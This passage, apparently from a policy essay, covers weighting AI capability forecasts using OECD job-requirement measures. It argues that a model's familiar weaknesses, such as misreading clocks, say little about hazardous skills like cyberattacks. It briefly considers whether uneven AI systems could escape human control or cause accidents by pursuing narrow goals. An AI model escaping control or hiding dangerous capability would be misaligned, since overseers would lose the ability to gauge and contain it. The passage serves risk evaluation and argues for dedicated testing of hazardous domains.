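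Weights could also come from what different occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes how the OECD compares its nine indicators with those requirements to estimate which jobs are most exposed to current AI. The OECD stresses that this doesn't predict job losses, so a verdict using those weights would only concern AI's ability to do the work.

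The ministry should also state how much of the weight falls on domains with no scored forecasts. If the scored domains have 70% of the weight and an average error of +6.6 points, the errors in the other 30% would have to average below about −15 points to make the overall average negative. That might be unlikely for the domains in the survey, but it is quite possible for robots.

### Familiar weaknesses and hidden dangers

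A model's everyday mistakes are weak evidence that it isn't dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of models could carry out a serious cyberattack, and that 50% of those models misread clocks, compared with 60% of the others. Learning that a model misreads clocks lowers the chance that it is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%, because the mistake is nearly as common among dangerous models as among the rest. The same reasoning applies to any familiar weakness that has little to do with the hazardous skill.

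A broad weakness is better evidence, because scores on text and code benchmarks correlate strongly. A model that does badly on nearly all of them probably isn't an expert hacker. Morris and colleagues treat rising general ability as an early warning, since complex attacks usually combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. But they add that one ability far above the general level could surprise anyone who tracked only that level. *A Definition of AGI* also allows that an AI able to engineer a pandemic, or one able to run a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid, might arrive before an AI with the full range of human abilities.

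A model's weaknesses also give less protection when a person can make up for them. A criminal who uses a model to find flaws in a bank's software can read a clock himself if the model can't. Missing abilities matter more when the model acts alone. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control because it depends on people to fill its gaps. They also point out that a system with superhuman technical skill and little common sense could cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences.

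Hazardous domains therefore need their own forecasts and their own tests, both of the model alone and of a person working with it. The row for a hazardous domain should stay empty until someone has run those tests, even if the model does badly at reading clocks and running errands.
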